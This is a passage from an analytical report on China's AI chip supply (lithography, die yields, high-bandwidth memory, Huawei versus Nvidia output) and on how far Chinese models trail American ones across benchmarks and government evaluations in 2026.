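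SMIC also depends on foreign DUV machines, which Western governments could stop ASML from selling or repairing. A domestic alternative went into production in July 2026, and Shanghai Aishengna planned to deliver its first machines that year, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (James, 2026) puts the number at roughly five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The first customers are SMIC, its competitor Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. ASML's comparable figure is 130 machines a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

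The news surprised forecasters. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project had expected Chinese DUV machines to reach commercial scale only in the mid-2030s. That forecast could still be right, because five machines a year is not commercial scale and a factory needs time to get good results from a new machine. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) gives 2038 as the date for the first viable Chinese machine that can make 7-nanometre chips. Chinese suppliers also have less than 1% of the market for the resist that these machines need.

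### The EUV prototype

In December 2025, Reuters reported that a secret government project in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, had built it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. An EUV machine fires a laser at molten tin 50,000 times a second, which turns the tin into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Mirrors then focus the light. The Chinese machine could produce the light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

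The optics were the weak point, because the Shenzhen team had struggled to get mirrors comparable to ASML's. The German company Zeiss makes those mirrors, and each takes months to produce. The team salvaged other parts from older ASML machines.

ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. China may be faster because it is copying a machine that works. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer now an analyst at SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that the project was technically feasible and "just a question of timeline".

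There has been little visible progress since. The prototype had still produced no chips in August 2026, according to James. In October, a Shanghai start-up called Langdao Silex unveiled an EUV light source that it said had 90% Chinese parts, and promised to bring it to market within three to five years. Levi Li's *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (2026) gives its power as 15 watts. ASML's production machines use light sources of 250 watts or more, so with the same optics and resist, each exposure would take at least about 17 times as long with the Chinese source.

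Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thought announcements of EUV progress might be meant to persuade Washington that its export controls were pointless. Ahn said that China had caused a similar stir with a DUV machine a few years earlier, but that Ahn had never heard of anyone using it in mass production. Another analyst, in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*, said China was about where ASML had been 15 years before its first commercial EUV chips.

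### Faulty dies and scarce memory

Even a good factory scatters tiny defects across its wafers, and a large die is more likely to contain one than a small die. In a simple model, the share of working dies is

Y = e^(−DA),

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those chips work, only 12% of dies the size of a large AI processor, 800 square millimetres, would work at the same defect rate.

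This probably explains why the Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI chip of 2026, does less arithmetic than its predecessor, the 910C. The older chip contains two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the new one has two of about 400. At the defect rate in Epoch's example, the change would raise the share of working dies from 18% to 35%. Since more of the smaller dies fit on a wafer, each wafer would produce more than three times as many working dies.

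Huawei could previously use larger dies because many of them came from Taiwan. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Chris McGuire, 2025), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says that TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024 that export controls should have kept from Huawei. Huawei now relies much more on SMIC. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) says that only a fraction of the Ascend 950's dies and memory stacks meet the target specification. Huawei pairs the weaker processors with the weaker memory and sells them as lower-grade versions of the chip.

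High-bandwidth memory was the tightest limit on Huawei's production in 2026. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign memory before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch expects this stock to run out in 2026. The Chinese company CXMT is only beginning to make high-bandwidth memory in quantity.

Huawei therefore designed two versions of the Ascend 950. The 950PR suits the first stage of inference, in which the model processes many tokens of the user's input at once. It probably uses a slower kind of memory that CXMT can already supply. The 950DT is for generating the answer, which depends more on memory speed, so it gets the scarce high-bandwidth memory.

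Memory is also where China could improve fastest. Epoch projects that CXMT will devote 100,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory in 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch considers Chinese memory two generations behind the best, while Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts it only one generation behind. Both project that China will make much more high-bandwidth memory, but Korean and American producers will also expand.

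### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

In its May paper, Anthropic says that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It attributes the figures to an analysis of the two companies' roadmaps, and they match McGuire's. But McGuire presented them as an aggressive case in which Huawei made twice as many chips as in the main forecast, where its share was under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027. Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, therefore quoted the figures more favourable to Huawei.

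Epoch's estimate of a roughly 25-fold gap is independent because it starts from how many chips Huawei could build with the memory it could get. Epoch arrived at 1.5 million chips with the computing power of 880,000 H100s, or 3.8% of Nvidia's 23 million H100 equivalents. The high end of Epoch's range is 6%.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei chips | Nvidia chips | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
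|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, main case | 1 million | 6.75 million | under 3% |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4% |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.8% |
| Epoch AI, with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | 5.9 million | about 0.5% |

The last row understates what China can make by itself, because it leaves out 750,000 of the 950PRs with slower memory. Adding them brings the total to about 500,000 H100 equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's output. The rest of Huawei's 2026 production, a little over two-fifths, depends on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory.

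None of these figures compares the two countries' whole industries. Google and Amazon also design AI chips, as do Cambricon and Alibaba in China. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that Huawei will make 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

The investment firm Bernstein is far more optimistic and expects China's capacity to make AI chips to exceed Chinese demand by 2028, according to Forkast. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch's forecast that Huawei, using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, will make about a million H100 equivalents that year, slightly fewer than SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone already has. Bernstein could be right if "demand" means the number of domestic chips that customers will buy, but Chinese labs could surely use far more computing power than Epoch expects Huawei to supply.

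Huawei's chips come closer to Nvidia's in memory speed than in arithmetic. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the Ascend 950 in 4-bit arithmetic. Assuming a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000, Epoch calculates that a dollar buys 3.4 times as much arithmetic from Nvidia but about the same memory speed. Huawei's chips are therefore better suited to running models for customers than to training them.

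### Software and DeepSeek's experience

Developers usually write a model in a general programming framework, and a layer of software translates it into instructions for a particular chip. Nvidia's layer is called CUDA and Huawei's is called CANN, which far fewer engineers have used.

DeepSeek discovered the difference when it tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch still considers CANN years behind CUDA. Shan and Patel disagree and call Huawei's software ecosystem "already mature and well developed". They may be judging it partly by what DeepSeek's engineers, who are unusually good at programming chips directly, can do with it. On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek released versions of several of its core software tools for Ascend, which other developers can now use.

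TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that on December 1 DeepSeek also published the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* reports the company's statement that Ascend chips were already handling large-scale user traffic for the model, and that this proved domestic hardware could provide AI services to the highest standard. "Large-scale" traffic could still be a minority of the model's total.

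The performance figures in 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) are good, but they depend heavily on caching. With inputs averaging about 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token of an answer was 277 milliseconds, and the model then produced about 138 tokens a second for each request. The system had already processed 97.2% of the input in earlier requests and could reuse the results. Each 950DT processed nearly 930,000 input tokens a second, but did new calculations for only about 26,000 of them.

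DeepSeek put revenue at about 118 yuan ($17.50) per chip per hour at off-peak prices. At that rate, a chip running around the clock would earn its assumed $20,000 price in about seven weeks, before the costs of electricity, servers and staff. Huawei's chips are evidently good enough for a profitable service if a company can get them and has engineers who can program them well.

Zhipu has also moved a popular model, GLM-5.3-Flash, to Chinese hardware. The model runs on a cluster of more than 100,000 domestic chips. If each chip were as fast as an Ascend 950, the cluster would have the computing power of about 50,000 H100s. Like DeepSeek's announcement, this move concerns inference.

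Training is harder because a slow connection or a single failure can hold up thousands of chips. Huawei has its own Pangu models, but Shan and Patel point out that it has no frontier lab to show what its chips can do. Brokers quoted in 中财网's *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) expect inference to run on Ascend and training on Nvidia's GPUs.

Other labs could then keep more of their Nvidia chips for research, as Zhipu does. The benefit will shrink as those chips age, unless the labs can replace them or learn to train on Chinese ones. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028.

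### Cheap electricity and inefficient chips

Yao considered electricity one of China's significant advantages. *The Weakest Link*, a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that China uses about twice as much electricity as the United States and that its government can plan power stations and data centres together. American data centres nevertheless used more electricity than Chinese ones in 2024, at 184 to 231 terawatt-hours compared with 140.

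Plentiful electricity can make up for inefficient chips if a country has enough of those chips. If electricity were the only limit on both countries, and China had twice as much available for AI but its chips used three times as much per operation, China would have two-thirds as much computing power as the United States. It now has between a tenth and a seventh as much.

But chips limit China more than electricity does. If each of the 1.5 million chips Huawei makes in 2026 drew two kilowatts, including cooling, they would use about 26 terawatt-hours a year, out of the roughly 10,000 that China uses. At eight cents a kilowatt-hour, the power for one chip would cost about $1,400 a year, so even free electricity would save only 7% of the chip's assumed price annually. China's advantage in electricity would matter much more if American companies had chips they could not power. Slow permits for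 power lines and data centres could cause this, but such a power shortage would hold the United States back without giving China more chips.

### Could relief come by 2031?

Several important developments could happen just before or during the period in Li Guangmi's question, which begins in January 2029.

| Development | Expected date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First Chinese-made immersion DUV machines delivered | 2026 | Production plans |
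| Huawei chip close to the speed of Nvidia's B200 from 2024 | Late 2028 | Huawei's roadmap |
| Working chips from the Shenzhen EUV prototype | 2028 or 2030 | Government goal or insiders' estimate |
| Langdao Silex's EUV light source on the market | 2029 to 2031 | Company's promise |
| First Huawei AI chip with stacked processor layers | 2030 | Huawei's roadmap |
| Viable Chinese EUV machine | After 2036 | Experts interviewed by Jo |

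Mass production comes long after a first working chip, so EUV will probably contribute little before 2031 even if the insiders are right. Huawei's stacking technique, LogicFolding, avoids EUV by putting one layer of circuits on top of another. It should work first in phones, because a stack is useful only if both dies work, and smaller dies are less likely to have defects. If 70% of phone dies work, as in Epoch's example, about half of all pairs would be good, but fewer than 2% of pairs of 800-square-millimetre dies would be. Nvidia also plans to stack its processors from 2028, with much denser circuits.

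More memory is most likely to ease China's chip shortage. In an optimistic scenario from Epoch, China increases its production of wafers for high-bandwidth memory eighteenfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei could then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, at least 13 times its output in 2026. That would be half to four-fifths of what Nvidia is making now, but at most 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

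Domestic chips could therefore support a large and profitable AI industry in China by 2030 without giving Chinese labs as much computing power as American labs have. China started on DUV machines earlier than expected, which is a reason to distrust the most pessimistic dates. But to meet Yao's first condition in time, China would have to beat the forecasts for printing, memory and chip design at once, while Nvidia and its suppliers kept improving.

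## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Most measurements published since the summit do not support Tang Jie's suggestion that the gap between Chinese and American models might be widening. In mid-2026 the best Chinese models were about as many months behind as in January, or slightly fewer, and the percentage difference in test scores had shrunk a great deal. The main exceptions are some of the hardest hacking and mathematics tests, on which leading American models still score more than twice as high.

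### What counts as a widening gap

The gap between Chinese and American models can mean the difference in their scores on the same day, or the number of months Chinese models take to match American ones. The difference in scores can grow even if the lag stays the same. Suppose Chinese models always match American ones seven months later. If the best American model gains 15 points a year, the best Chinese model is 15 × 7/12 = 8.75 points behind. If American progress doubles to 30 points a year, the Chinese model falls 17.5 points behind. A customer comparing the two models would then find the difference twice as large, although the lag is still seven months.

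American progress has already sped up once. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. The best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year. At that rate, a seven-month lag equals about eight points; at half that rate, it would equal about four.

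The effect is larger for abilities that grow exponentially. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) writes that the length of programming tasks models can complete, measured by how long a person would need, doubles about every four months. If Chinese models stayed seven months behind, American models would always manage tasks about 3.4 times as long. Chinese models would be at three hours when American models reached 10, and at 30 hours when American models reached 100.

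The lag is usually more useful for answering Li Guangmi's question, because a Chinese company has to eliminate it to take the lead. The difference in scores matters more to customers, who choose between the models currently on sale.

A stable lag does not prove that Chinese labs could keep pace alone. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, Tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate capabilities China developed itself from those it derived from the United States, for example through smuggled chips or distillation. If American models help Chinese labs build theirs, faster American progress would also speed up Chinese progress, and the lag might hardly change.

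### Percentage differences

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March, which Caixin Global (2026) described as near parity. American and Chinese models had swapped places at the top of rankings several times since early 2025.

Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm, has published several figures over the year for the gap between Chinese and American models. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the gap was 9% in May and 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a figure of around 3% by October, down from 15% earlier in the year. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 helped narrow the gap in June, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, helped narrow it further by October.

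These are large changes, but percentage gaps become harder to interpret as scores approach the maximum. Suppose an American model scores 60 out of 100 on a test and a Chinese one scores 51, which is 15% lower. A year later they score 95 and 92, and the gap is only 3%. But the Chinese model now makes 60% more errors than the American one, up from a little over 20% more. If the remaining questions are the hardest ones, the American model's advantage in ability may have grown.

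Bloomberg's figures are therefore good evidence that Chinese models have caught up on the tests it uses. But the best models get nearly everything right on those tests, so the figures are weaker evidence about how the models compare on harder work.

### Lag in months

Epoch AI used its index to estimate how far Chinese models trail American ones. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score so far and counts the time since the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier was American, and Chinese models were seven months behind on average. The lag ranged from four months to 14 months, the time China took to pass GPT-4.

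That analysis ends just before the summit. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI instead compared open-weight models with closed ones, a reasonable substitute because nearly all leading Chinese models were open-weight. The open-weight models lagged by an average of four months. Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. Under a stricter rule, which required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the lag rose to six months.

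Epoch had found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so on this measure the gap grew by a month. But the best open-weight models were American for part of that period, and an average over almost three years is a poor guide to how far China trailed in January 2026.

In the individual scores that Epoch published with the analysis, DeepSeek-V3.2 was 7.7 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro on the day of the summit. In early March, after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was 9.5 points behind it. By late April, Kimi K2.6 was 7.8 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, almost exactly the January difference. The apparent widening of the gap by March and its rapid narrowing by late April were mostly effects of release dates.

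Experts' estimates vary more. In October, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China was two to three months behind, or about one generation of models. A month later, in Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang estimated the gap at six to nine months. Neither explained how he arrived at his figure, so the difference is not evidence that the gap grew in those weeks.

### Tests by the US government

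The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, runs its own tests of Chinese models. It uses item response theory, a method developed for human exams, to put models and tasks on one scale. If a model's ability is θ and a task's difficulty is δ, the probability that the model succeeds is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales them so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in the odds of success.

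In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 800 points to GPT-5.5's 1,260. That gap multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time. CAISI judged DeepSeek's model to perform about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. It also fitted a straight line to each country's successive best models and found the American line roughly eight months ahead.

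On the benchmarks DeepSeek itself chose, however, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models that were only two months old.

CAISI might have an interest in showing that American models are better, since its parent department administers the export controls. But it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one of them. It also controlled how many tokens each model could use and gave them all the same agent software, which is based on Yao Shunyu's ReAct method. Outsiders cannot repeat all its work, because PortBench, one of the tests on which Chinese models do worst, is not public.

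CAISI did not publish an estimate of the lag in months for January 2026. The closest baseline is its November 2025 test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which did worse than GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4 on hacking and software engineering tasks (CAISI, 2025). Opus 4 had come out in May 2025, so K2 Thinking was more than five months behind in those two fields when Moonshot released it.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

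Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. It reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, and Zhipu placed its abilities between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 had come out less than three weeks earlier.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) was less favorable. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but its overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. In hacking, it was similar to Opus 4.6, from February, a lag of about four months. On PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language and pass hidden tests, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, while Opus 4.6 had scored 60% in an earlier CAISI report.

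Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out a month later and alarmed Silicon Valley far more. Until then, American officials and AI leaders had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the gap had narrowed to "something approaching a matter of weeks" (quoted in Shen, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, 2026).

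K3 also became the first Chinese model to lead Arena's ranking for front-end code, in which people vote for the better of two results. The Decoder gives its rating as 1,679, compared with 1,631 for Fable 5. If the ratings follow the usual chess formula, voters would prefer K3's work to Fable 5's about 57% of the time.

Within a week of K3's release, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested its hacking ability. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relied mainly on ExploitBench. This benchmark contains 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns points for each stage it completes, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control.

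*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, which the institutes did not name. K3 did not achieve full control in any of the 41 cases, while the leading American models did so in 20 on average.

The second test was a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 completed 17 of the attack's 32 steps, and the best American models completed 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so six and seven times. GLM-5.2 had reached only step 11 on average, so Chinese models had improved considerably in a month.

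The institutes called the results preliminary because they had run only a small set of tests. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the private security company Irregular, found a similar pattern. K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a challenge in one of Irregular's test suites, but it solved none in a harder one.

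How far behind K3 was therefore depends heavily on the test:

| Test | K3's position at release | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Front-end code | Ahead | Arena's votes |
| Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months behind | scaling01's calculation |
| Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months behind | scaling01's preliminary score |
| Hacking | About six months behind | Chris McGuire's reading of the joint test |
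| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | More than seven months behind | Score below that of GPT-5.2 Pro |

McGuire gave the figure for hacking in the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). He put the overall lag at six to eight months and said that China was "not falling further behind", although, as a supporter of strict export controls, he might have been expected to play down Chinese progress. Fedasiuk's estimate of a "matter of weeks" is close to the lag on the Artificial Analysis index.

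### Why rankings and government tests disagree

Developers choose which results to publish. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot reported, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 points out that these benchmarks included no tests of hacking or very long documents and little serious mathematics, and that 24 of them tested agents or images. The results support Moonshot's claim that K3 is a very good model for agents and programming, but they cannot show that it was as good overall.

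Independent rankings have a similar problem if they concentrate on a few kinds of work. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Chinese labs have worked hard on both because customers pay for them, so the index may be a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor guide to general ability.

Easy tests also make models look more alike. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Mythos Preview, then the strongest American model it had tested. On three sets of school mathematics competition problems, both models scored at least 95%, and their scores differed by an average of 0.1 percentage points. On PortBench, a harder test, Mythos Preview scored 80%, 38 points more than GLM-5.2. An average over many easy tests and a few hard ones would make the models look nearly equal, even though one was much better at difficult work. CAISI's method reduces this distortion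 because success on an easy task barely changes its estimate of a strong model's ability.

Labs can also train for public tests, sometimes without meaning to. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and thinks this may be because open-weight developers optimise more aggressively for public scores. But K3 did very well on at least one private benchmark, AA-Briefcase. Artificial Analysis keeps all of its tasks secret, and they require a model to read thousands of complicated files and produce documents such as spreadsheets. K3 came second with a rating of 1,543, just behind Fable 5's 1,574, so its success at office work was not just the result of practising on known questions.

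However, K3 took nearly an hour per task on average and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. A ranking that sets no limit on how long models can work will favour a model that makes up for weaker reasoning by doing more of it. CAISI limits the resources each model can use on most of its agent tests, which puts such models at a disadvantage. Both approaches are fair, but they measure different things. A customer who needs one important report may not mind waiting an hour, but a lab running thousands of research agents would mind a great deal.

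Hacking may be an unusually weak area for Chinese models. The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training on another model's answers, may explain K3's low score. The public versions of American models have safeguards that restrict hacking, so a rival copying their answers would learn less about it. CAISI and AISI switched off these system-level safeguards for their tests, and K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The results are therefore a good measure of what each country's developers can build, but K3 might refuse hacking requests less often than the public versions of American models.

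Epoch's index and CAISI's overall assessments estimate the general lag better than any single ranking, because they cover more kinds of task and account for difficulty. They also make K3 look less like a sudden break. The blogger thezvi notes in *On Kimi K3* that K3's preliminary score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. That score suggests China had kept improving at the same rate, and the model's enormous size may explain much of the improvement.

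### Models that Americans had not released

Tang argued partly that public comparisons leave out the best American models. Claude Mythos Preview is a well-documented example from 2026. Anthropic's staff could use a version of it from February 24, according to the company's documentation. Selected partners got access on April 7. The public got Fable 5 in June, which scaling01 thinks is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos. Anthropic's employees therefore had a model of roughly this quality about 15 weeks before the public did.

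In late February, the best public American model on Epoch's index was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 156.6 points, and Kimi K2.5 was 8.4 points behind it. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview, which was not public at the time, would have scored 161. If so, Kimi K2.5 was almost 13 points behind the best American model, and the public scores understated the gap by about a third. The 4.4-point difference equals almost four months of progress at the recent American rate.

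Epoch acknowledges this weakness in its index and says its figures may understate the true gap. It also lists another unreleased American system from 2026, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, but gives it no overall score. Nobody outside the Chinese labs knows how good those labs' unreleased models are.

Mythos Preview is some evidence that American companies had begun to hold models back for longer, which would make the real gap grow. Anthropic limited access to the model because it was so good at hacking. scaling01 suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models in July because the rules on releasing them were unclear. Tang was therefore right that the public could not see the whole American lead, and the hidden part probably grew in the spring. Much of it became visible when Fable 5 came out.

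Mythos Preview also shows how backward-looking and forward-looking lags can differ. The usual lag is backward-looking and measures how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. A forward-looking lag measures how long China will take to match today's best American model. The two would be equal if both countries' scores rose smoothly at the same rate. scaling01 put K3's backward-looking lag at about five months, but the Chinese trend would not reach Mythos Preview's level until March 2027, 11 months after that model's release to partners. Moonshot's and Zhipu's individual trends, which are less certain, would reach it in late December 2026, a lag of eight to nine months.

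The forward lag is larger mainly because Mythos Preview was a big jump. This lag is a forecast and could easily be wrong, but it is closer to what Tang meant than a ranking of models already on sale. It can also be clearly tested. If no Chinese model matches Mythos Preview by the spring of 2027, the lag will have grown to about a year.

### Whether the gap has widened since January

The measures give somewhat different answers, partly because few of them have a figure for January.

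| Measure | Around the time of the summit | Later figures | Has the gap widened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Intelligence's score difference | 15% | 9% in May, 6% in June, about 3% in October | No, it has narrowed sharply |
| Stanford's score difference | No January figure | 2.7% in March | Unknown |
| Difference on Epoch's index | 7.7 points | 7.8 in late April, about 4.5 in July | No, it has probably narrowed |
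| Lag on Epoch's index | 7 months, average for 2023 to 2025 | 4.4 to 5.3 months in July | No, it is probably shorter |
| CAISI's overall assessment | No January figure | 8 months in April, 6 in June | No sign of it |
| Score difference on ExploitBench | No January figure | 36 percentage points in early July, 44 in late July | Possibly |

The July figures for Epoch's index depend on scaling01's preliminary score of 155.5 for K3, which could plausibly be from 154 to 158. Fable 5 scored 160. Even if K3 scored only 154, the gap would be smaller than in January.

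The ExploitBench row is the best evidence for Tang's view. In CAISI's report of July 8, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2, then the best Chinese model, scored 21%. In the joint report two weeks later, the leading American models averaged 76% and K3, the new Chinese leader, scored 32%. The American score rose by 19 points, compared with 11 for the Chinese one. Test conditions may have changed slightly, since GLM-5.2's score rose by three points between the reports, and one benchmark over two weeks is a very small sample. Still, the results are consistent with the frontier speeding up and the gap widening.

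Tang's warning was reasonable in January, but the following months mostly did not bear it out. The gap in Epoch's index did widen until March, and American companies had a much better model in private than any they were selling. Chinese labs then caught up with most of what American companies had already released, and came close to their new models on ordinary commercial work.

The table has only one measurement from after July, Bloomberg's October figure. In the October China Daily article that reported this figure, Tang no longer spoke of a widening gap, but said that China still had to catch up in advanced chips and the basic design of AI systems, and needed more breakthroughs of its own.

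In late November, several reports predicted that the lag would grow. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, problems with domestic chips and American efforts to stop distillation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) lists Zhipu's GLM-5.5 among the flagship models already delayed. A nine-month lag would be clearly longer than K3's five months in Epoch's index, but only slightly longer than the eight months CAISI measured in April.

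Moonshot normally leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Longer intervals would increase the average lag even if new models were no further behind at release. Suppose a company's models are always five months behind American ones when they come out, and American models improve steadily. If the company releases a model every six months, its lag grows from five months to 11 before the next release and averages eight. If it releases one every 12 months, the lag grows to 17 months and averages 11.

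China as a whole would do better than that, because DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Tencent release models at different times. But they all face the same limits on renting American chips, so their delays could easily coincide. A delay to GLM-5.5 also makes Zhipu less likely to match Mythos Preview by the end of December, the date its trend implied in July.

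## Whether Chinese labs find new methods or follow known ones

A Chinese lab can stay within a few months of its American rivals by learning quickly from them. Yao Shunyu thought that to get ahead, China would need more people willing to work on unproven methods. Chinese labs have published several methods that developers elsewhere now use, but most make an existing approach cheaper. The largest change in AI methods since 2023, the use of reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, began at OpenAI.

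### The panel's diagnosis

Yao blamed a preference for safe problems, too much attention to leaderboards and a late start. Lin Junyang added that wealthy people in China avoided risky investments. But Yao also said that American labs might differ more from one another than from Chinese labs, and that Chinese labs varied too. Li Guangmi had asked about a single company, so this variation makes the national generalisations less important. In ChinaTalk's translation, Yao praises DeepSeek for caring less about scores and asking what is right to do and what feels good to use. One such lab could take the lead even if the others kept chasing rankings.

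Chinese labs have a commercial reason to chase good benchmark scores. Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that they need these scores to gain momentum and make a name for themselves.

The late start is a weaker explanation. Yao dated the start for Chinese labs to 2023, but two of the other panelists had begun earlier. In 2019, Tang Jie's lab at Tsinghua paused its successful research on graph neural networks and knowledge graphs to concentrate on large models. This was a considerable risk, although OpenAI had already published GPT-2 that year. Lin was working on large models at Alibaba by 2021. Yao may have had a narrower kind of research in mind, and he thought much of the gap might be a matter of time.

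Investors have been bolder than Lin suggested, covering the heavy losses of start-ups such as Zhipu in 2026. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the problem was never money but the ban on advanced chips. Still, buying shares in a company whose models already sell is much safer than paying for research into continual learning.

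Founders have their own reasons for caution. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency that the leaders of Chinese labs can't forget how the state treated Alibaba co-founder Jack Ma when it cracked down on technology entrepreneurs in 2020. Price wars also leave them less money to risk. David Lin reports in *Forged in a Knife Fight* (2026) that ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99% in May 2024 and that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days.

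### Methods that began in China

DeepSeek's work on reinforcement learning and attention is the best-known Chinese contribution.

| Method | First published by | Built on | Since used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) | DeepSeek, February 2024 | OpenAI's PPO, 2017 | Mistral in France, Ai2 in the United States |
| Multi-head latent attention (MLA) | DeepSeek, May 2024 | Google's multi-query attention, 2019 | Moonshot, Mistral |
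| Muon for very large models | Moonshot, 2025 | Muon, by the American researcher Keller Jordan and collaborators, 2024 | DeepSeek |

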